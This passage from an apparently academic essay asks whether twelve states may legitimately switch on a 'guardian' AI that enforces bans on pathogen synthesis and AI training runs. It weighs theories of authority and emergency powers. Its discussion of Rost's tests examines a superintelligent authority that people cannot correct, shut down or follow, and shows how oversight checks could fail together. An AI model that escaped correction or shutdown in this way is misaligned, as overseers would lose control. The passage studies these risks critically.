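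Arguments from safety can also justify far-reaching restrictions. Mittiga suggests that a climate emergency might legitimate restrictions on meat, censorship of climate denial, and a body that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes. He would allow these measures only where they are necessary and proportionate, but they show how a short list of prohibitions might grow. If saving lives justifies a ban on synthesising a pathogen, it might also justify a ban on publishing its genome, and then surveillance of the people who could work it out.

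### Doing better by obeying

The argument so far shows why someone may use force to keep people safe, but not why anyone should obey. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to derive a duty to obey from the good that obedience does. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes his subject as how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would better follow the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding than by deciding for themselves. Reasons in this sense are different from desires. A terrorist has a reason not to kill strangers even if he wants to.

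According to Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz also held that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others", because it replaces the reasons on which it depends. A driver who accepts a speed limit does not weigh it against her own opinion of the road, since the officials who set the limit have already considered the road. *The Service Conception* sets out an independence condition, which restricts authority to matters on which it is better to act correctly than to decide for oneself. Most people, for example, would not let even an expert with an excellent record choose their spouse.

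This applies, for example, to a ban on synthesising listed pathogens. In an invented case, a thousand biologists each want to make a pathogen for research, and each believes that her laboratory is safe. 990 of them are right, but each of the other ten laboratories has a 1% chance of an escape that kills a million people. If every biologist follows her own judgement, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. If each project would save ten lives, a ban would lead to 10,000 deaths that the research would have prevented. The biologists all have the same reason to save lives, and as a group they act on that reason much better by obeying the ban.

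Raz's thesis applies to individuals, however, and the 990 biologists with safe laboratories would save more lives by going ahead. But none of them can tell that she is one of the 990, because the ten who are mistaken feel just as sure. Given what each biologist knows, her project would kill 100 people in expectation and save ten. Once inspectors can reliably identify the safe laboratories, this reasoning no longer applies to those that pass, so Raz's thesis supports a licensing system better than it supports a flat ban.

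A cap on AI training runs is harder to defend in this way. Engineers have reason to avoid a race in which nobody stops to check for danger, and a common limit could help them avoid it. The limit could help even if the exact number were arbitrary, just as drivers benefit from a rule about which side of the road to use. But people may reasonably think it important to decide for themselves how the cap distributes wealth and power, and if so, the independence condition fails.

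Raz's critics doubt that someone gains authority over others because they would do better by obeying. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that this benefit is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a man with diabetes would eat better if he obeyed his neighbour, a dietician. He may be foolish to ignore her, but that gives her no right to forbid him dessert. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis fails to identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. If only the benefits of obedience counted, an elected parliament and an unelected committee that passed the same laws would have equal authority.

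A defender of the guardian can reply that the man with diabetes harms only himself, while a biologist with an unsafe laboratory endangers other people, who are entitled to demand that she stop. Their demand gives her a duty to comply, but she owes that duty to the people at risk. It does not yet show that she owes anything to the guardian or the governments behind it.

### Serving the public interest

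In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* ("The Euro Rescue as a Problem for Democracy"), Scharpf (2013) writes that on further reflection he would give output legitimacy priority over input legitimacy. He reasons that coercion and the demand for obedience can be justified only because, and only when, they serve the common interest of the governed and justice among them. In ancient China, a dynasty that failed to meet this standard lost the "mandate of heaven". Democracy came later and has more preconditions, and one of its main benefits is that voters can dismiss a failing government long before its failures lead to revolution.

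Scharpf gives output priority as a condition that all rule must meet, but the rest of his article suggests that it is not sufficient. During the euro crisis, creditor governments and European institutions lent money to indebted states on harsh terms that voters in those states could not change by electing someone else. Scharpf argues that German voters could authorise their government to accept obligations for Germany and to agree to general rules for all member states, but not to impose severe sacrifices on the Portuguese, who would experience this as rule by foreign governments.

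The twelve states would have a similar relationship to the other 60% of humanity, except that Portugal had at least joined the currency union by treaty. But the euro crisis is an imperfect test of the prevention view, because the policy also produced bad results. Unemployment in Greece and Spain had passed 25% when Scharpf wrote. His complaint about foreign rule might have carried less weight if the rescue had brought quick prosperity.

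Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, offers a fuller defence of output legitimacy for institutions above the state. Like Scharpf, he takes it to mean more than efficiency. An international organisation has it to the extent that its results serve the global public interest, so it must be able to restrain powerful factions, protect human rights and base its decisions on sound knowledge. This may require some insulation from international politics, where factions exert pressure. Suppose the largest AI company in the twelve states lobbies ministers to set the training cap just above the size of its next model. Independent inspectors might then protect the excluded 60% better than a conference of those ministers.

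Steffek also warns of technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume citizens have without ever comparing them with what citizens say. He wants institutions that keep factions at a distance but allow wide debate about the public interest when needed. A guardian could prevent every pandemic and still fall short of this standard, for instance if its list exempted its makers' own laboratories.

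### Experts and bosses

Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to command the "expert/boss fallacy". A virologist who knows which organisms could start a pandemic is worth consulting, but her knowledge alone does not entitle her to lock other people's laboratories. Rost finds the same distinction between advising and commanding in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court let judges consult the program in sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, but did not let it determine the sentence. A guardian could not be limited to advising, because its purpose is to stop people.

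The best reply comes from Estlund's own book *Democratic Authority* (2008). He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders passengers to help the injured. A passenger who objects that he never agreed to take her orders must still obey, because it would be wrong to refuse his agreement while lives depend on the rescue. Her authority comes from the emergency and her place in it, and doesn't require her to be the wisest person on the plane. Similarly, no one has the right to refuse to accept a ban on releasing plagues.

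The comparison is fairly close for the ban itself but weaker for the states that would impose it. The passengers have one obvious person to organise them, whereas the twelve states are one of many possible coalitions. The states might also have time to agree with others on who should take charge.

A related defence uses fiduciary theory, which Evan Fox-Decent applies to the authority of states, according to Rost. A trustee can have power over someone who did not choose them, provided they act in that person's interest. Rost considers this the theory most favourable to a limited AI authority. The theory also requires that the arrangement remain revocable, so it could not justify a guardian that nobody can switch off.

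The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by people who claim to know best, an idea that goes back to Plato. Dahl argued that such rulers would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he applied the argument to nuclear strategy, where experts know more than the public about missiles but have no special competence in the moral choices.

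A guardian that enforced only a short list of rules would need less knowledge than Plato's rulers did. It would have to recognise dangerous organisms and training runs, but not work out how a whole society should live. A superintelligence might well know enough to do this. Rost thinks this possibility means we must decide whether Dahl had found a limitation of human beings or a feature of all government. The limitation looks human where technical knowledge is concerned, so a machine could overcome it.

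Virtue is a harder problem. People judge officials partly by their conduct over many years, under laws and colleagues that can restrain them, but the makers of a guardian would have to predict how it would behave once nobody could restrain it. Dahl's objection also applies to the makers. The twelve governments would choose the list and decide when the machine was ready, and the machine's abilities would not make them less self-interested.

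### How much danger is too much

Mittiga later expanded his argument into a book. Reviewing it in *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, Brinkmann (2025) doubts that safety can be separated from acceptability as neatly as the two levels of legitimacy require. Every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and it seems that its citizens should decide how much. The same is true of catastrophic risk. A guardian might cut the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% by closing every virology laboratory in the world, but people who need new vaccines could reasonably reject that trade-off.

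The best answer is that doing nothing also exposes people to a level of risk they did not choose. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over thirty years is about 45%. It is hard to imagine any community knowingly accepting that chance so that its neighbours can synthesise listed pathogens without inspection. Some risks are so large, and so easy to reduce, that no reasonable group would tolerate them. This answer does not help us choose between annual risks of 0.2% and 0.1%, where reasonable people would disagree about what the extra safety is worth.

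Brinkmann also argues that the case is weaker for threats that fall short of total collapse. In the book, Mittiga describes political catastrophe as scarcity so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by preventing others from meeting theirs. Brinkmann accepts that the threat of such a disaster could justify large departures from ordinary morality. Lesser threats leave more to weigh, just as a patient who faces a reduced quality of life has more to weigh than one who will soon die without drastic changes. An engineered pandemic that killed one person in fifty would kill about 160 million people, yet most countries might still have working parliaments afterwards. Living well would remain possible, so Mittiga's priority argument would not settle the matter. Defenders of a guardian would have to compare the lives it saved with the freedoms it removed.

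Brinkmann's third criticism concerns relations between states. Bangladesh may want to protect its people from climate change but lack the power to do so, and Mittiga's formula seems to make its government illegitimate because of a danger it did little to cause. Brinkmann adds that the theory's implications for international institutions are unclear. The twelve states could not simply say that weaker governments had lost their standing to object by failing to protect their citizens, especially if the danger came from laboratories in those twelve states.

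### Permission without a duty to obey

Most of these arguments support a permission to coerce. Mittiga explicitly leaves open whether people have a duty to obey a legitimate government. Hobbes claimed they do, but he derived that duty from a covenant in which people authorise their ruler, or from the promise of the conquered to obey in return for their lives. So even his theory needs a kind of consent, and a guardian that one coalition switched on would not have the consent of everyone else.

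On Williams's account, if the twelve states announced only that the guardian would block certain acts, they would be using force against outsiders without claiming authority over them. If they also said that outsiders would be wrong to look for ways around it, they would owe each outsider a justification that did not rest on the guardian's strength alone. Winning people over afterwards might not help, because Williams holds that acceptance does not count if the coercive power itself produced it. This might happen if the guardian's makers used the same technology to shape the news.

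Raz's argument goes further, since it can give most biologists a duty to comply with a well-designed pathogen rule, even on some occasions when the rule is mistaken. But it has to establish authority separately for each field, and partly for each person. Buchanan and Keohane's right to rule would give people a reason to respect new rules because of who made them. A good record on pathogens does not create that reason in advance for a rule about AI training, let alone for rules the twelve states might add in ten years. Raz's test also requires that people be able to judge the guardian's record, which is difficult when success means that nothing happens.

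### Acting now in the worked case

On the prevention view, the twelve states should switch the guardian on. Three years of drafting would add 5.3 percentage points of risk, or about 53 million expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The excluded governments' complaint that they had no part in the drafting would have to be extraordinarily serious to outweigh that.

The figures change if much of the danger comes from the twelve states themselves. Suppose their own laboratories account for three-quarters of the 2% annual risk, and the guardian removes nine-tenths of the risk wherever it operates. Running it only at home, where their own parliaments could authorise it, would reduce the worldwide risk to 0.65% a year, or about 1.9% over the three years. Extending it to everyone else would reduce the three-year risk to 0.6%. The case for coercing outsiders would then rest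 on a difference of about 1.3 percentage points.

That is still about 13 million expected deaths, so the case for blocking pathogen synthesis everywhere holds. But the twelve states would have to restrain their own laboratories at least as strictly as foreign ones. Mittiga denies emergency powers to a government that is the source of the threat. Mittiga's example is Chile in 2019, when the government sent militarised police against students protesting over metro fares, then declared martial law as the unrest grew. Twelve states that raced to build dangerous AI and then banned everyone else from doing so would be in a similar position.

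If results alone make the rules legitimate, the drafting conference is useful only to the extent that it improves the rules. A guardian can enforce them without anyone's willing compliance, so once the list was good enough, the twelve would never have a reason to let the other states rewrite it.

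## The case for requiring both a fair origin and good results

The world could end up with rules too weak to stop a plague under the authorship view, or with rules that only twelve governments are ever allowed to change under the prevention view. A third position requires a guardian's rules to have both a fair origin and good results. Its defenders have to specify how fair the origin and how good the results must be, and what follows when the rules do well on one test and badly on the other.

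Buchanan and Keohane developed a prominent standard of this kind for bodies such as the WTO and the UN Security Council. They start from why people judge legitimacy in the first place. Governments may agree that some institution should regulate trade but prefer different ones, and if each government supports only an institution it considers fully just, none will work. People therefore need a shared test that is less demanding than justice but still excludes serious wrongs. A guardian would have far more coercive power than these bodies, so its makers should have to show at least that it passes this test.

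### Why treaties and world votes are not enough

On the traditional view in international law, an institution is legitimate if states consented to it in the proper way. Buchanan and Keohane reject this because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Such governments lack legitimacy, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane also reject the more practical argument that every state should have a veto because vetoes protect the weak. Tyrannies would get a veto too, and weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states when those states act outside international bodies than when they act within them.

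Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, thinks they dismiss state consent too quickly. A consent rule can stop a great power from bullying a small democracy, and many global bodies do not represent weak states on equal terms. This reply has some force in the worked case, where a small democracy outside the twelve would lose its veto without gaining a say in the institution.

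Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that global democracy is possible in the foreseeable future. The world has no political structure through which everyone could control global institutions, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. There is no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems, and no consensus that the world needs a government. Democracy worth having also depends on a free press and on institutions that check officials. But these are mostly obstacles to governing the world by regular votes, and a single referendum on a short mandate would depend less on these conditions.

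### Five conditions and the twelve states

In place of both ideas, Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. No single democracy has a veto, since a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging one objected. Consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate, because a poor democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, voters have very little influence over officials many steps removed from them, and people under dictatorships have no part in the process.

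The twelve states fail this condition when they switch the guardian on, because even if all twelve were democracies, dozens of other democracies would be outside the group. They could meet it sooner than they could satisfy the authorship view. If they won over most of the other democracies within a year, the delay would add 1.8 percentage points of risk, compared with 5.3 for three years of drafting with everyone. But the consent must also be ongoing. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty, but under the night-watchman post's rule, retiring the guardian takes a consensus of major powers, so a single power could keep it running after most democracies had withdrawn their consent.

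The condition of minimal moral acceptability is much easier to meet. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which are physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. Stopping a training run or the assembly of a virus violates none of these. The guardian's methods could, for instance if it repeatedly cut a region's electricity to halt one data centre and hospital patients died. However, a guardian could meet this condition while ruling five billion people without asking them.

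Comparative benefit means that the institution provides benefits people could not otherwise obtain. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too disruptive or expensive. The twelve states' guardian cuts the yearly risk by 1.8 percentage points compared with doing nothing. If human inspectors and compulsory screening of DNA orders could bring the risk down to 0.5%, the guardian's own contribution would be 0.3 points, a sixth of what the twelve states claim. That would still prevent about three million expected deaths a year if a catastrophe would kill a billion people, so the guardian passes, though by a much smaller margin.

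Karlsson Schaffer asks who is supposed to benefit. An agreement to prevent irregular migration might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries while harming the people who hoped to migrate. A cap on training runs would similarly protect everyone from uncontrolled AI but also preserve the lead of the companies that already had the largest models. Buchanan and Keohane do not explain how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

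An institution lacks integrity if its conduct departs badly from its own procedures or goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. In the same decade, the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending standards less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. A guardian would fail in the same way if it required an inspection before every large training run abroad but waived the requirement for companies in the twelve states. Nobody could judge a guardian's integrity on its first day, because integrity shows only in conduct.

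Outsiders will often be unable to check any of this directly, so Buchanan and Keohane also require institutions to be open. They compare an outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably conclude that something is wrong with a car if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. A legitimate institution must release the information that critics need, justify its controversial decisions in public, and let outsiders challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Openness also gives officials a reason to behave well, because they cannot predict when scattered critics will piece together the evidence.

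The twelve states could partly achieve this by publishing the method behind their 2% estimate, logging every intervention and admitting auditors from excluded countries. They would have good reason to conceal some detection methods, since attackers would read the log too. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to transparency, but the more the twelve conceal, the closer the rest of the world comes to the car buyer's position.

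Openness may also resolve less disagreement than Buchanan and Keohane hope. Karlsson Schaffer complains that they treat political disagreement as if it were a lack of knowledge. Better information could show whether the 2% figure is right, but people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a country should give up an AI industry to reduce that figure, because they value wealth and safety differently. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge moral disagreement and want informed deliberation to narrow it, but they give no procedure for cases where people still disagree after deliberating.

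### How far one kind of legitimacy can replace another

These conditions need not carry equal weight. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may accept a body they had little say in if its policies work well, or an ineffective policy if they had a large part in making it. On this account, the amount required of each cannot be fixed, and the twelve states might need less outside support if their guardian performed better.

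Good procedure cannot make up for a shortage of input or output legitimacy, so the twelve could not replace the missing votes by giving every excluded laboratory a quick and impartial appeal. But bad procedure can damage both kinds of legitimacy. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. According to Schmidt, the scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, such as its work on enlarging the Union, and helped Eurosceptics who said the Union was undemocratic. If journalists discovered that an inspector had approved a dangerous laboratory because a minister's brother owned it, people would probably begin to doubt the guardian's safety record and the good faith of the governments that created it.

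Schmidt's evidence is at least as much about what citizens accept as about what they ought to accept, so it bears more on sociological than on normative legitimacy.

### Making rules and applying them

A guardian's defenders might say that it needs little input because it makes no rules. Erman (2018) gives this idea some support in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. She argues that the right principle of legitimacy for a global body may depend on its function, such as making law, making policy, implementing decisions or monitoring compliance, and develops five principles that vary by function.

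The body that writes the pathogen list may need a strong democratic basis, because it decides what billions of people are forbidden to do. The AI that applies the list may instead need to be accurate and impartial. Passengers don't vote on airport scanners, but they can reasonably insist that the scanners treat everyone's luggage alike. The demand that people have a say in the rules would then fall on the twelve governments, and handing enforcement to a machine would not weaken it.

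However, it is difficult to build an AI that only enforces. Suppose a biologist orders DNA for a virus whose genome matches a listed one at 95% of its positions. If the list does not say how close a match must be to count, the guardian has to decide, and its decision will act as a rule for every later order. The guardian would also detect, judge and stop an act in one step, whereas most countries divide such functions among police, prosecutors and courts. On Erman's approach, it would have to meet the standard for each function it performed. Its makers could shrink its role by having it pause doubtful orders until a human panel ruled on them, but the panel would then be making rules and would need the authority to do so.

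### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

The problem becomes harder if the guardian is a superintelligence. Rost describes a limited authority that would have a fixed mandate, such as monitoring existential risks, and would leave all other powers with national and local governments. He assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, so an AI that doesn't try would be a separate problem. He tests the arrangement on six dimensions, and it fails on four of them for structural reasons that would persist however it was designed.

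| Dimension | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers question and penalise it? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
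| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

The arrangement fails on subsidiarity because success would tend to widen the mandate. Legislatures that saw the AI perform well would give it more tasks, and in a crisis it might exceed its powers and win approval afterwards. Even if each transfer were democratic, together they could leave national governments with little to do. Independent judges might police the limits of the mandate. A single system also leaves the world unprotected if it breaks down, and several AIs that checked one another might solve this resilience problem.

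Rost doubts that new institutions could repair the other two structural failures. John Rawls held that those who use political power must be able to justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent citizen can follow it. Researchers may find ways to make an AI's hidden reasoning visible, but that will not help if people cannot follow it. Non-domination fails for a similar reason. When officials have too much power, citizens can narrow their mandate or replace them, but if an AI's power comes from its greater ability, a replacement AI would have it too.

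Rost expects the reasoning to be incomprehensible because an AI restricted to arguments people can follow would lose much of its advantage. This seems too strong for parts of a guardian's work. Finding a hidden laboratory might take superhuman skill, but an ordinary test could show that one of its vials contains smallpox. A claim that an unfinished training run would have produced an uncontrollable AI is much harder to check, so Rost's argument applies better to the cap on training than to the pathogen list.

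To put numbers on Rost's comparison with central banks, suppose that three checks on a bank (its published minutes, questioning by legislators and the power to replace its leaders) would each miss a serious fault 20% of the time. If the checks work independently, because legislators can consult inflation figures and their own economists when the minutes are vague, all three miss the fault in only 0.8% of cases. With a superintelligence, all three checks would depend on the overseers' ability to understand it, whether they were reading its reports, questioning it or deciding whether to replace it. A fault that got past one check would then probably get past the others, and the combined failure rate could be close to 20%.

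Critics may suspect that Rost built his conclusion into the test, since he took its dimensions from theories that require citizens to understand and contest power. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, and that central banks largely satisfy the demand for accountability. The test can therefore tell human institutions apart, but this does not fully answer the objection, because an AI defined as exceeding human understanding could hardly pass a test of whether humans understand it. Rost accepts that the AI's failures may reveal limits in the theories as well as in the AI.

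### A public demand for both tests

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence until it has both scientific consensus on its safety and public support. The first condition concerns the likely results, and the second gives people a say in whether to proceed. The AI Safety Newsletter described the signatories as the broadest group yet to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

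Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a national US poll that the Institute released with the statement. In it, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. So most respondents made their support depend on expert judgement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description omits the requirement for public support, without which the prohibition would remain even if scientists were satisfied.

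The statement does not specify which public has to agree or how to measure its support. A favourable poll might count, so this input requirement is weaker than requiring that the public help write the rules. Even so, the twelve states have not obtained this much agreement from the rest of the world.

If their guardian were a superintelligence, the twelve would object that waiting is dangerous. Suppose it took five years to secure scientific consensus and public support. At 2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 9.6%, compared with 1% with a guardian that worked. But a superintelligence switched on before scientists agree that it is safe could itself cause a catastrophe. If the chance of that were more than about 9%, waiting would be safer, even for someone who cared only about results.

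### When the conditions conflict

Suppose the twelve states' guardian could cut the yearly risk to 0.2% without outside consent, while a weaker guardian that every democracy would approve could cut it only to 1%. The first does better on comparative benefit but worse on consent, and a list of conditions does not determine which is legitimate. Karlsson Schaffer concludes that Buchanan and Keohane have listed several separate values, which are often incompatible and share no common scale. He thinks the list is useful but applying it takes political judgement.

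Rost avoids the problem by making every dimension necessary, so that a proposal fails if it falls short on any one of them. Almost nothing passes this test, since he concedes that existing unelected institutions do not fully satisfy all six dimensions either. Buchanan and Keohane are more flexible. They treat their three conditions on conduct and benefit as what Rawls called "counting principles", so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. They also imply a rough order of importance. A body that protects basic rights might be legitimate despite poor integrity if the alternatives were grim and it had the means and the will to reform, but success in liberalising trade could not excuse human rights abuses.

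Someone could develop this into a ranked set of thresholds for guardians:

1. The guardian must not persist in violating basic human rights, whatever it prevents.
2. It must keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below a stated limit.
3. Among the guardians that pass both tests, the one with the widest democratic consent is legitimate.

With a limit of 0.5%, only the twelve states' guardian qualifies. With a limit of 1.5%, both qualify and the democracies' guardian wins. The result depends on the limit, so if the twelve states choose it after building their guardian, they can set it so that they win. Governments could reduce this bias by agreeing on the limit before any of them knew which coalition would have a guardian first. They might manage that even if they could never agree on whether authorship matters more than safety, because they would only have to agree on how much danger to accept.

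## The case for acting first and seeking authorisation afterwards

Governments could agree on an acceptable level of danger before anyone has a guardian, but the twelve states in the worked case already have one, and no such agreement exists. Defenders of a fourth position argue that these states should switch the guardian on now and ask the rest of the world for authorisation afterwards. They accept that lasting rules need authorship, but deny that it must come first when the danger is urgent.

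Doctors reason this way when an unconscious patient arrives bleeding. They operate without consent because they cannot ask and waiting might kill the patient. Once the patient wakes, they ask about further treatment. Similarly, the twelve states would be permitted to coerce from the first day, but would gain a right to rule only if the excluded 60% later approved the rules, with real power to reject or rewrite them. If those people refused, the guardian would have to stop or change.

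Abraham Lincoln also acted before he had authorisation in 1861. Congress was not in session when the American Civil War began in April, so he enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus on his own authority. When Congress met in July, he said he had trusted it to ratify his actions. In August it approved his military orders as if it had authorised them beforehand, but it did not authorise the suspension of habeas corpus until 1863. By August the armies had already fought a major battle, and members who disliked Lincoln's methods could hardly disband the new regiments. The excluded states would face similar pressure if, after three years, their laboratories had come to rely on the guardian and dropped their own precautions.

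### The Roman dictatorship

The usual model for emergency authority is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. Rome normally had two consuls, who served for a year and could block each other's decisions. When this arrangement was too slow to deal with an invasion or revolt, one of the consuls could name a dictator on the Senate's advice. The dictator could command without a colleague's veto. His term ended when he had dealt with the danger, or after six months at the latest. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks.

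A dictator also had to preserve the constitution. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in his *Discourses* that a dictator could decide alone how to respond to the danger, but could not take away the authority of the Senate or the people, or replace the city's old institutions. He thought the office served Rome well, and that the harm came from citizens who seized power for themselves or held commands for too long. Sulla took the title in 82 BC with no fixed term and the power to rewrite the laws, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

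Lazar (2013), in *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night*, separates the legitimacy of emergency power from the dangers of using it. The Romans were cautious with the dictatorship but accepted it as a proper part of a government they expected to adapt. Defenders of a guardian AI could likewise admit that switching it on is dangerous without conceding that doing so is illegitimate.

However, the twelve states would meet few of the Roman conditions. They would appoint themselves, and their three years of drafting would be six times a dictator's longest term. No world constitution exists for them to preserve, so the nearest equivalent would be to leave national governments and treaties alone and never use the guardian to win territory or trade concessions. A Roman dictator worked alongside magistrates who would still be in office after he left, and his soldiers knew when his term ended. The guardian's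 makers would have no such people to rely on, so they would have to build the end of its term into the guardian itself.

### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino describe two modern versions of emergency powers in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). In the constitutional or "neo-Roman" version, the constitution gives an official temporary special powers to restore the ordinary order. For example, Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 lets the president take the measures that circumstances demand if a grave and immediate threat has interrupted the normal working of government. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, but none of them can stop him. These powers have the same purpose as the Roman ones, but the French president decides when to use them, whereas in Rome somebody else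 made that decision.

Ferejohn and Pasquino observe that stable democracies now rarely use such clauses. Instead, their parliaments usually pass ordinary statutes that give the executive extra powers, supposedly for a limited time. Parliament and the courts keep working throughout, but the statutes may remain after the emergency and become part of normal law.

Emergency powers have outlasted the events that prompted them. Charles de Gaulle invoked Article 16 of the French constitution in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. In 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed or re-enacted the Act's powers for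 a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law.

Whoever holds emergency powers usually also holds the secret information about whether the danger has passed. A politician who ends an emergency will be blamed for the next attack, but risks little by extending it. Some threats also have no clear end. No one can surrender on behalf of all terrorists, and Mittiga notes that the threat of terrorism has kept the United States in a continuous state of exception since 2001.

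There may also be no old order to return to. Scheppele (2023) argues in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* that governments typically change the normal rules in an emergency instead of temporarily suspending them. Levinson and Balkin write in *Constitutional Dictatorship* that the US Congress usually does not repeal the powers it grants in a crisis, and that presidents keep them for future use, sometimes in very different contexts.

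A guardian would make most of these problems worse. Its makers would know far more than anyone else about the attacks it had stopped, and nobody could confirm that the last dangerous laboratory had closed. Any government that voted to switch it off would risk being blamed for whatever happened next.

### Lazar and Wallace against Mittiga

In January 2025 the *Journal of Democracy* published a debate over whether climate change is an emergency. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reject the idea that failures of climate policy justify authoritarian government, even temporarily. They hold that emergency powers are strictly necessary only when a situation is urgent and dangerous, so that the government must respond, and also sudden and temporary, so that ordinary legislation cannot deal with it properly. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but legislators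 have time to make laws about it. They conclude that people who want emergency powers for the climate believe that democracies will not act, not that they cannot, and that using such powers against an unwilling public means rejecting democracy.

Lazar and Wallace do not object to acting first in itself. They argue that an emergency in a constitutional democracy changes only the order of deliberation, so the government acts and then legislators, judges and voters decide whether to ratify or revise what it did. In their view, anybody can proclaim a crisis, but a legal emergency exists only when the competent authority declares it. By late 2024, 2,364 governments at various levels had declared climate emergencies, mostly without changing anyone's legal powers.

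Lazar and Wallace warn that real emergency powers, once routine, are like a loaded gun left on a table for anyone with a cause to pick up. Their example is Germany's Weimar Republic, whose leaders repeatedly governed by presidential decree when parliament failed. By the time the Reichstag burned in February 1933, such decrees seemed normal, and the Nazis easily obtained one that suspended civil liberties.

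Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies that he also accepts emergency powers only when they are necessary, and that he does not support authoritarian regimes. But he considers it ad hoc to require that the danger be sudden and the response brief, and thinks these requirements serve mainly to exclude climate change. He imagines scientists discovering an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century and could kill most life. Countries could prevent the disaster only by starting sweeping joint measures immediately and continuing them for decades. Mittiga thinks this should count as an emergency that could justify special legal powers, even though the danger is not sudden and the response is not temporary.

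He sets three conditions for using such powers:

- They must be necessary, which means that no other viable option would work at the speed or scale required.
- They must have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency.
- They must be proportionate, so that the government uses them only as far as the response requires and only in the relevant areas.

The asteroid example shows that a distant and lasting danger can require immediate work, but it's less clear that it requires bypassing a legislature. With decades left, parliaments could spend six months on an asteroid law, and if they rejected it, the problem would be the unwillingness that Lazar and Wallace describe. If only a rocket launched within the next month could deflect the asteroid, a government might be right to launch it without a vote, but it would still have time to legislate for the decades of work that followed. Emergency authority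 therefore seems necessary only for steps that would become impossible before a legislature could authorise them.

Mittiga also asks who the proper authorities are. If an emergency is whatever they declare to be one, Lazar and Wallace need to explain why so many official climate declarations do not count. Mittiga thinks the fossil-fuel industry and its allies have captured Western governments, and would give legal authority to citizens' assemblies, ideally with members drawn by lot. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace deny that they endorse existing institutions as they stand. The question is even harder for a guardian, because a national constitution can name the officials who may declare an emergency, but no constitution lets twelve governments declare one for the whole world.

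### Whether a guardian would meet the conditions

If the twelve states' estimates are right, the danger is serious enough, but it is less clearly sudden. Releasing an AI model that helped amateurs design pathogens could raise the risk overnight, but researchers have warned of such models for years, and the guardian would take time to build. If the twelve built it in secret when they could have been drafting rules with other states, they are partly to blame for the lack of time.

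The danger is not temporary either. People will not forget how to make a pathogen, and cheaper computing may let small groups train AI systems that only large companies can train today. A guardian given emergency authority for as long as the danger lasted might keep it forever. Authority on those terms fails Lazar and Wallace's test. It is also a problem under Mittiga's, because a guardian might suppress the danger every year without ever ending it.

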